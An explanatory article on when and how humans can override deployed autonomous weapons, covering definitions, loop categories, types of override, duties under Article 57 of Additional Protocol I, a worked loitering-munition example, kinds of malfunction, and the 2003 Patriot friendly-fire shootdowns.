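# Human override of deployed autonomous weapons: when to intervene, and whose judgement to trust

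## What does it mean to override a deployed autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it. Overriding it means intervening after activation to change what it would otherwise do, for example by stopping an attack, sending the weapon elsewhere, switching it off or ordering it to fire. Armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person watching. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that these limits are loosening.

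Official definitions of an autonomous weapon are nearly the same. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) includes any weapon that can select a target (search for, identify and track it) and attack it without human intervention. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the phrase "select and engage", where "engage" means attack. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally settled on "identify, select, and engage" in its *Rolling text* (2025). Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. According to the UN transcript, the group's chair said in September 2026 that this makes a system autonomous if people name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. That month, 128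 states agreed on the group's text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. Most of those that the ICRC reviewed in 2019 ran on simple rule-based software, and a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised possible targets but left the decision to attack to an operator.

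An autonomous weapon may need to be overridden even when nothing is broken, because the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. For this reason the ICRC separates reliability (how rarely the weapon fails) from predictability (how well a user can foresee what it will do in particular circumstances). An anti-radar weapon may find the right type of signal every time, but its user still cannot say which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be near that radar.

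### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject usually sort these weapons by the place of a person in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval to attack. The American company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets by themselves. The operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

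When a human is on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it. Many of the guns and missiles that defend ships and bases have such an automatic mode. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect and fire on an incoming missile while a sailor watches and can stop the gun.

When a human is out of the loop, the weapon attacks and no person can stop it in time. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a cross between a missile and a drone) from the early 1990s. It circles over an area until it picks up an enemy radar, then dives on it. A newer example is Russia's V2U, which can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets even where jamming has cut off radio control.

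The distinction between a human "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is less firm than the terms suggest. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compare two imaginary weapons. People set limits on the targets in advance, and each weapon then chooses its specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A after that, while a person can override Weapon B but has very little time to do it. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether a human really controls Weapon B. If the time is too short for anyone to use, no human does, and Weapon B belongs in the same category as Weapon A even if its manual classifies it differently.

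The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", though crews reportedly run it with one in the loop. The Pentagon's categories are roughly parallel. A "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an "operator-supervised" one selects its own targets but a person can intervene. It can be hard to tell from outside which mode a crew has used, as with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded after a 2021 UN report on the drone's use in Libya that it had attacked there with no data link to an operator. STM disputes that it acted autonomously.

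### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition with a working video link to search a valley for an enemy air-defence radar. Before launch, the crew sets the target type, area, duration and maximum number of attacks. These limits are not overrides, because they are set before activation, but they determine how much is left to override later.

1. Detect. The munition's sensors pick up a radio emission. Everything is still open at this point: the crew can move the search area, cut the search short, call the munition back or bar it from attacking for a while.
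2. Identify. The software compares the signal with a stored signature. The crew can check the match against things the munition has no access to, such as another drone's camera or a message from a patrol, and can reject it. The ICRC found that in many existing systems an operator can verify the target before the attack.
3. Select. The software settles on one object to attack. A weapon with a human in the loop waits here for approval. A weapon with a human on the loop carries on unless someone vetoes the target.
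4. Attack. The munition dives. Whether anyone can still change the outcome depends on how its makers built it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew largely under a human pilot who gave up control only for the final dive. With a gun there is nothing to call back once the rounds have left the barrel, and the crew can only prevent the next burst.
5. Assess. Someone finds out what the munition hit. No override can undo the damage. But a ship's gun or a swarm of drones goes back to detecting, and then the assessment matters a great deal, because it may be the first sign of a runaway failure: a malfunction in which the weapon keeps making wrong attacks until someone stops it, something destroys it or it runs out of ammunition.

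A ship's gun goes through the same steps in seconds, which leaves far less room for any of these interventions.

A human choice made before launch can also become outdated before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether approval to attack the formation extends to a lone tank in the same area that supposedly belonged to it. An operator with a link to the swarm could decide whether to attack that tank, but the decision is left to the software if there is no link.

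### Stopping an attack and ordering one

The interventions in this example fall into six kinds.

| Override | What the person does | What the weapon can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rejects a target before the weapon fires | Search for and attack other targets |
| Abort | Stops one attack already under way | Attack other targets, if it is still usable |
| Redirection | Sends the weapon to another area or target | Attack there |
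| Suspension | Bars all attacks for a time | Keep sensing, and attack once the person lifts the bar |
| Deactivation | Switches off the weapon, or its ability to attack, for all further targets | Nothing, unless someone reactivates it |
| Ordered attack | Directs the weapon at something it has not selected | Carry out the strike, then resume its search |

Self-destruction and automatic shutdown are not on the list because no person acts at the time. Engineers build them into weapons for situations where human intervention is impossible or unsafe.

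Official texts deal almost entirely with stopping a weapon. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. The UN draft has provisions on timely deactivation and self-destruction. Ordering a weapon to attack something it has not attacked is also an override, but it gets little attention. The weapon may not have fired because its software found no match with the target profile, or because a limit on area or time blocked the shot. If the operator orders the attack anyway, the operator has selected the target, and the weapon works much like a semi-autonomous one for that strike.

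Stopping an attack and ordering one carry different risks. Stopping an attack that should have gone ahead is a false alarm, while failing to stop one that should not have is a miss. After a false alarm the target escapes, but there will often be another chance at it. A person who wrongly orders an attack directly causes harm that can't be undone. They also override some evidence, because the software's failure to find a match was some reason to doubt the target. A policy could therefore consistently let any operator stop a weapon at will but require a second person to confirm an ordered attack. The difference in risk is smallest in air defence. If the target is a missile seconds from a crowded ship, a false alarm can kill as many people as a wrongful shot.

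The ICRC points out that interrupting an autonomous system immediately can be more dangerous than waiting, and gives the example of an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. A munition that breaks off its dive still carries a warhead and has to come down somewhere, so a sensible override procedure for a weapon in flight includes a place to send it.

### What a supervisor needs

According to the ICRC, useful supervision requires all three of the following: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, either a permanent communication link or physical controls. An operator with a stop button and a full minute to press it is little use if the screen shows only a symbol marked "hostile". People have already died in friendly-fire accidents because operators had too little time to deactivate air defence systems before they shot down aircraft.

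*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the interface as the physical connection between operator and weapon, which the operator uses both to monitor the weapon and to take over from it. With a remote weapon, the operator gets much of this information through the same equipment that sends the order to stop, so one broken link can remove both the operator's awareness of what the weapon is doing and the means to stop it. Puscas adds that interfaces become more complex as weapons gain autonomy, and that operators then need more training to use them.

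To judge whether to step in, the operator must also have some idea of what the weapon is about to do, which depends on the environment staying fairly predictable. To ease this burden, the ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert, and enough time to respond, before an attack begins.

The three conditions make a good override possible but do not ensure it, and even when they are met, the ICRC does not regard supervision as a complete solution. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. They may also treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift moral responsibility onto it, which researchers call the moral buffer.

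Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect control. Under direct control, a person operates the system or can intervene in what it does, which covers humans both in the loop and on it. Indirect control is control by design, through testing, legal review and engineering that make the weapon reliable and predictable enough to trust. The override is a form of direct control, and they describe it as an insurance policy for emergencies. In practice, the two kinds of control depend on each other. The override button itself has to be designed, and a badly tested weapon will leave its supervisor with more emergencies than one person can handle.

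### When to step in, and who is more likely to be right

Whether an attack is wrong is partly a legal matter. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on states and people, not machines. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying targets and cancelling an attack that proves unlawful.

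A lawful target can stop being one between launch and impact. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. (This risk is much lower for tanks and warships, which are military by nature.) The bus's return to civilian use is a trigger for intervention, meaning a condition that gives a person a reason or duty to override the weapon. Malfunctions and events nobody planned for can also be triggers.

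Knowing what should trigger an override is different from knowing whose judgement is better, though discussions of human control often treat them as the same question. An operator might hear over the radio that friendly troops have entered the search area. That message is a trigger, and the operator can recognise it without deciding whether people or software have better judgement, because the weapon has no access to it. In another case, the operator might look at the same infrared image that the software has processed and, with no new information, see an ambulance where the software has classified the vehicle as a troop carrier. If accuracy were all that mattered, the right response would depend on which of them makes fewer mistakes with similar images and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

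One possible rule for the second case is a presumption in favour of human judgement, which treats the operator as more likely to be right when operator and weapon disagree. That is a claim about accuracy, and evidence could refute it. Human final authority is a different rule, under which the operator's decision prevails whether or not it is more likely to be right. Someone could accept that the software makes fewer errors and still support this rule, for instance because they believe a person should answer for every killing.

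Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that there must be guidelines on when a human can override a weapon, but they found none in the 2012 version of the Pentagon directive, the American policy they studied. The closest provision was a design requirement that a weapon unable to complete an attack in the time its operators intended must end the attack or seek further human input. The 2023 version keeps that requirement and also applies it to a weapon that cannot complete the attack within the intended area, but it doesn't list the circumstances in which an operator should step in.

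Their own test case shows how much such guidelines would have to cover. Weapon B is fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon and begins to attack targets other than those its operators first chose. The enemy weapon will not stop until it has destroyed Weapon B. A guideline on triggers could make any attack outside the original selection a reason to halt Weapon B. The operator might still wonder whether the software has correctly recognised new threats, and would have very little time to decide, knowing that halting the weapon could mean losing it.

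## Which new information must stop an attack already under way?

Unlike the Pentagon directive, the law of war lists conditions that require attackers to stop. They are in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

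The United States never joined the protocol. But *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The paper concludes that the article applies in full to autonomous weapons. The ICRC pairs paragraph 2(b) with rule 19 of its compilation of customary law.

### What Article 57 requires

The article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this duty has force of its own because "military operations" is a wider term than "attack" and includes troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. Some readers treat the duty as only a preamble. The difference matters for a loitering munition because it is debatable whether one that is circling without a target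 is attacking yet. If the attack starts only when the software picks a target, the duty to cancel may arise just seconds before impact. The duty of constant care covers the whole search either way.

Paragraph 2(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and Quéguiner adds that they must update their information if time passes between the planning and the attack. Paragraph 2(b) doesn't specify who it applies to, so Quéguiner reads it as covering everyone from the planners to the person at the trigger. On his reading, anyone who learns something during the operation that the planners did not know has a personal duty to act on it. He gives the example of a tank driver, ordered to destroy a bridge, who sees that a crowd of fleeing civilians has taken shelter underneath. The driver can't assume that the planners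 allowed for the crowd, so he must at least hold fire until the civilians can leave, or ask his superiors to confirm the order.

Other lawyers have objected that a tank driver cannot weigh military advantage. Destroying one bridge over a river achieves little, but destroying all of them may halt an army, so a strike that looks excessive to the driver may be proportionate as part of the whole operation. Quéguiner accepts that proportionality is hard to judge from inside one tank, but denies that the driver may therefore carry on. The option to suspend an attack helps here, because a person who has seen something alarming but cannot judge its importance can pause and ask someone who can.

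Quéguiner describes an aircrew who arrive over a supposed command centre and see a protective emblem on it, such as a red cross. They must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation that the target is military. Without that confirmation, the attack stays suspended, even if the crew can't prove that the building is a hospital.

Schmitt and Thurnher set the threshold for stopping an attack at doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Their factors include whether there will be another chance to attack. By that standard, the crew of a munition with half an hour of fuel left should pause on weaker evidence than a crew with a single chance.

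### Facts that can change the answer

| New fact | Why the attack may now be unlawful | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians enter the area | The expected harm may have become excessive | A patrol, a surveillance drone, or the munition's own camera |
| A soldier surrenders, or wounds leave him unable to fight | The law forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight | Someone with a close view of him |
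| Troops leave a school and the pupils return | The building has stopped being a military objective | Local people, intelligence staff |
| Medics turn a barracks into a hospital | The building now has special protection | Intelligence staff, or anyone who sees the emblem |
| The target loses most of its military value | The same civilian harm may now be excessive | Headquarters |
| A ceasefire begins | The attack breaches the agreement and may bring no military advantage | Headquarters |

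The weapon's own sensors would miss much of this. Military value is the hardest of these facts for them to detect, because it depends on the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a command post is worth more early in a conflict than when its army is close to defeat, and that a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far from the front. An attack can therefore become unlawful because its target has lost military value, even if the risk to civilians has not changed.

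Article 57 doesn't mention ceasefires. An enemy tank is still military equipment after a ceasefire begins, and the duty to stop attacking it comes mainly from the ceasefire agreement and the orders that implement it. Article 57 may still apply indirectly. If the ceasefire means that destroying the tank would bring no military advantage, any expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Surrender must stop an attack, but it can be hard to detect. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, worried that such a weapon might keep attacking a person who had stopped fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law already forbids this. They are right, but a crew can't apply the rule if it can't see the soldier's raised hands, and Schmitt and Thurnher themselves wrote in 2013 that software for recognising human intentions was in its infancy.

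### To whom must it become apparent?

Read narrowly, paragraph 2(b) creates a duty only once a person actually realises that something is wrong. Brazil recorded this understanding of "apparent" at the conference that drafted the protocol. Britain declared when it ratified the treaty that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Under these readings, a crew that launches a munition without a video link or a stop command could never breach the paragraph, because nothing would become apparent to them and they could not stop the attack. An army could therefore avoid the duty by buying weapons that cannot be recalled.

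The rest of Article 57 closes most of this loophole, because its duties of verification and constant care require attackers to seek information. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, states that the parties to a conflict can't rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. McFarland's argument in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* leads to a similar conclusion. Because people bear the legal obligations, he argues, they must keep the practical ability to meet them when they use an autonomous weapon. Being unable to stop an attack would therefore be a weak excuse for a commander who chose a weapon that nobody could stop.

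Often someone else in the force has information that the person at the controls lacks. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, borrows an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. An operator watches a target network while a cyber attack awaits approval, and must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible. With a loitering munition, the equivalent would be a patrol that spots civilians and has a way to reach the munition's crew. If the patrol's message gets no further than its own headquarters, the attack continues even though the force has the information.

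A weapon's software may be able to recognise some of the information that should stop an attack. Jensen, who holds that the law does not require human judgement in targeting, thinks every autonomous weapon should be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors. He expects states to test for this in the legal review they carry out before adopting a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a simpler mechanism, which they call "shut-down criteria". People set a limit in advance, for example on the number of civilians near a target, and the weapon breaks off or asks an operator for guidance when it detects more. This can work well for civilians in the open, but not for a fact that nobody thought to include or one that the sensors can't detect, such as a ceasefire.

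Outdated information can also go uncorrected when people are involved throughout. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These reports describe AI-assisted targeting, not an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose Maven software the US military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that it was at fault. If the reports are right, more human involvement at the moment of attack would have helped little unless somebody had checked whether the intelligence was still current.

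### Weapons that nobody can recall

An artillery crew can't call back a shell, and nobody thinks this makes artillery illegal. Jensen quotes a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which traces the inability to recall a weapon back to the first human who threw a rock in anger. McFarland adds the examples of missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that armies leave unattended for long periods. So Article 57 can't require every weapon to have a means of recall. Jensen nonetheless says every autonomous weapon must have one, without explaining why a missile should be exempt.

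The best explanation is that the crew's information has much longer to go out of date. A shell typically lands within a minute or two, at a place somebody chose. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can fly for up to nine hours while it looks for a radar.

Suppose civilians turn up unexpectedly at a site at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that some arrive within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−t/5). This is about 0.3% for a shell in the air for one minute, 12% for a munition that strikes after 40 minutes, and 83% for one that strikes after nine hours. These figures depend entirely on the assumed rate, but over short periods the risk grows almost in proportion to the time.

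When the search area is wide, the crew must watch every site the munition might strike, because they don't know which one it will hit. If there are ten such sites, the chance that the one it eventually strikes has changed after 40 minutes is still 12%, but the chance that at least one of the ten has changed is 74%.

A long flight alone is less of a concern. The AGM-129A, an American cruise missile that Schmitt and Thurnher mention, has a range of up to 2,000 miles and would take hours to fly that far, but its planners know the target and can study who lives nearby before launch. Mines combine a long wait with an unknown victim, so they look like the closest precedent for an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall. That precedent is discouraging, because the states that joined a 1997 treaty have banned anti-personnel mines.

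Schmitt and Thurnher place the "decisive juncture" at the order that sends the weapon into battle. A pilot can sometimes reconsider until impact, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must make the same judgements in advance, including how accurate its sensors are, how quickly the surroundings might change and whether its programmed limits suit the place. The longer the weapon runs without new human input, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a "pattern of life" analysis, a study of when people come and go in an area, which may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. If the commander knows that jamming or deep water will cut the link to the weapon, the launch is probably the last opportunity for human judgement.

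On this view, a commander may lawfully use a weapon that nobody can recall if the commander can reasonably expect at launch that conditions will stay acceptable for as long as it could attack. That expectation would often be reasonable for a ten-minute search over open sea, but rarely for a nine-hour search near a town. Schmitt and Thurnher also require geographical limits on any weapon that can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, and arguably time limits, because few places are always free of civilians.

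*Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military education site Grounded Curiosity, takes the stricter position that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that armed forces may have to design and use these weapons at human speed. This position reflects a concern that SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as growing distance in "time, space and understanding" between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Schmitt and Thurnher already accept much of this for long searches in their principle about elapsed time. The disagreement matters most for short searches in nearly empty places, and governments in Geneva are still arguing over whether to require reassessment while a weapon is operating.

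McFarland treats intervention as risk management rather than giving a single answer. Soldiers who operate a weapon by hand comply with the law mostly by using it in a certain way. With an autonomous weapon, the control system takes over part of the operator's role, so the responsible person must instead watch for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and respond to them. This requires enough information about the attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does.

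How much capacity to intervene is needed depends on the risks. Other weapons share some of these, but McFarland identifies three that come with autonomy: the behaviour of complex software, its tendency to fail in conditions its developers did not prepare it for, and runaway failure if nobody can intervene. A short search over empty desert would therefore need less capacity to intervene than a long one over a busy road. He also accepts that autonomy may reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely.

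McFarland's approach explains why the law allows shells, and it does so without giving every autonomous weapon the same exemption. Its weakness is the vague word "unacceptably". He gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two careful commanders could apply his test to the same munition and disagree.

The limit is firmer if the army has an alternative. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, it is unlawful to use an autonomous weapon that is likely to cause more civilian harm than an available human-controlled one, unless the human-controlled weapon would make success less likely or put its operator at significant risk. Quéguiner similarly argues that a state has no duty to buy the most precise weapons, but must use them once it owns them and can practically do so. He acknowledges that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the armed forces. If he is right, the same reasoning should apply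 to recall, and an army that has munitions both with and without a recall link would need a good reason, such as heavy jamming, to send one without a link over a populated road.

### How crews have called off attacks

Quéguiner discusses a case from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A pilot had already released a guided weapon at an enemy radar when he noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon away, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods. The radar remained a lawful target, and some damage to the church might have been lawful too, so the pilot may have done more than Article 57 required.

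In the other case, on 14 April, NATO had already attacked a convoy several times, believing it to be military, when its planners began to have doubts because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but notes that the planners may still be liable, because the doubts should have arisen before the first attacks. Software that only compared each vehicle with a target profile would not have had the planners' reason to suspend the attack, because it would not have taken into account how the enemy normally behaved.

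Some loitering munitions make it easier to call off an attack after it has begun. The Switchblade 300, a small American munition, has a "wave-off" function that lets its operator break off an attack shortly before impact and try again later. The operator of Israel's Harop can also abandon an attack and return the munition to its search. In both cases, the operator must be watching and the communications link must be working.

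### A road that refugees begin to use

A crew launches a munition to spend up to 40 minutes searching 12 kilometres of road for enemy tanks. Drone footage from just before launch shows no civilians. After 25 minutes, refugees begin to enter the road at its southern end, on foot and in cars.

The refugees' arrival doesn't automatically end the mission. A tank eight kilometres to the north is still a lawful target, and destroying it may not endanger any of them. But the estimate of civilian harm that justified the launch is now out of date. To update it, somebody must know how many refugees there are, where they are heading, how close they are to any tank and how far the warhead's fragments travel. The munition's camera might count people in the open, though it could miss those inside cars or under trees. The decision also depends on the military value of destroying a tank that day, which only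 the commander can judge.

Suppose first that the crew have a video link and a patrol warns them at minute 27. They should suspend all attacks immediately, because they don't yet know how far the refugees have spread and the munition can keep searching for another 13 minutes. If a second drone finds the northern half of the road clear, they can send the munition there. They will have to keep checking that it stays clear, because a car at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes, while people on foot cover less than one.

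If the crew do nothing, the munition finds a tank at minute 33 with 30 refugees close by. The software has identified the tank correctly and nothing has malfunctioned. Whether the attack is lawful now depends on the expected harm to the refugees. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest, purely as an illustration, that accepting one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If each refugee has a one in ten chance of dying, the expected toll is three deaths, which is above that limit, so the crew must abort. A munition that is programmed with the limit and can detect the refugees should break off by itself.

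Suppose the munition can receive a stop command but sends back no video. Its crew will then know to stop the attack only if the patrol's report reaches them. Headquarters must connect "refugees on the southern road" with a munition the patrol may not know exists. If that takes ten minutes, the order to stop arrives at minute 37, four minutes after the strike.

If the munition has no link, the patrol and the crew may both know about the refugees and be unable to stop it. The legal judgement then depends on whether the commander could reasonably expect, at launch, that the road would stay empty for 40 minutes. If fighting was already driving people out of a nearby town, the commander probably could not, and should have shortened the search, excluded the southern end or used a munition with a link. If nobody lived within a day's walk, the launch may have been lawful even if refugees die, because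 the law judges commanders on what was reasonable to expect at the time. The duty of constant care continues after the launch, and the patrol can still try to keep the refugees off the road until the search ends at minute 40.

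## How can an operator recognise and stop a malfunctioning weapon?

In the refugee example, the munition worked as its makers intended, and the crew had to stop it because conditions on the road had changed. A malfunction can be harder to spot, because nothing outside the weapon has to change. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a failed weapon may keep functioning in a very altered way. An operator who waits for the weapon to shut down will miss such failures.

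### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a loitering munition dives on a farmer's tractor instead of a tank. At least four different faults could be responsible.

An operator can often see that hardware has broken, because the picture blurs, the munition drifts off course or a warning light comes on. But some hardware fails without any visible sign. The British jet that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 probably had a power failure in the device that identified it as friendly, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.

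The software may contain an error that makes it do something its programmers did not intend. Such an error can also be obvious, as when the computers on eight F-22 fighters all shut down as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). Other errors only produce a wrong number, which looks just like a right one on the screen. Even rigorous testing can't remove every error. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code for the most carefully tested software. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

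A weapon's software may run as written but misidentify targets in conditions it was not built for. Engineers call such software brittle. For example, a program tested in open desert might match a tractor half hidden by a hedge to the profile of a tank. The operator would see what looks like a normal match on the screen, because the camera works and every check inside the weapon has passed.

The operator can notice this fault only by comparing the weapon's output with something else they know. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

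Finally, an enemy may be interfering with the weapon. Operators tend to notice jamming because the video or position signal drops out. Spoofing, or feeding the weapon false data, is designed to look normal. An enemy who has learned how the software reacts can also trick it with decoys, which leave no trace in the code. A high confidence score on the screen is little reassurance. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image-recognition software identified animals or objects, with over 99.6% confidence, in patterns that look like static to a person.

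An operator who sees the munition heading for a tractor can abort the attack without knowing what went wrong. The cause matters afterwards, when someone must decide which other weapons are safe to use. A broken part may affect only one munition, but an unsuitable target profile, a software error or a successful hack could affect every munition of that type. After a hack, the operator also can't assume that the display is accurate or that the stop command works.

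### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. It has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify, and the Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to defend against ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly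 jets in under two weeks.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system sent the jet an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

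Scharre reports that this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. (The British summary calls the battery "autonomous", but by this it means that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters.)

Several faults had combined. The Tornado's identification device was not working. Patriot's programmers had based its criteria for an anti-radiation missile on missiles from all over the world, which made the criteria so broad that a descending Tornado met them. This software problem is the third kind of fault, a program working as written in a setting it did not suit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace, and they had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

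The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false warnings. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence.

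Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to check again. Hawley writes that on 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries wanted to prepare for a possible attack and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and Hawley believes the interceptor's own seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

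Central Command gave a different account, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and a second battery did the same seconds later. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, and it also shows why the matching reports were weak evidence, since two radars affected by the same interference can both report a missile that isn't there.

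An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. The panel identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents:

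- The main "friend or foe" system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Patriot batteries, warning aircraft and warships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 friendly flights and only nine missile engagements.

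Those numbers affect how far an operator should trust a missile symbol. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the warnings would be wrong. In a war with thousands of missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same software's warnings would be far more likely to be right.

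The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new displays, software and training. Hawley agrees that the Army had trusted the system naively, but he is less hopeful about supervision. He argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. A general described the task to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In automatic mode, crews also had few opportunities to influence the system short of stopping it. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

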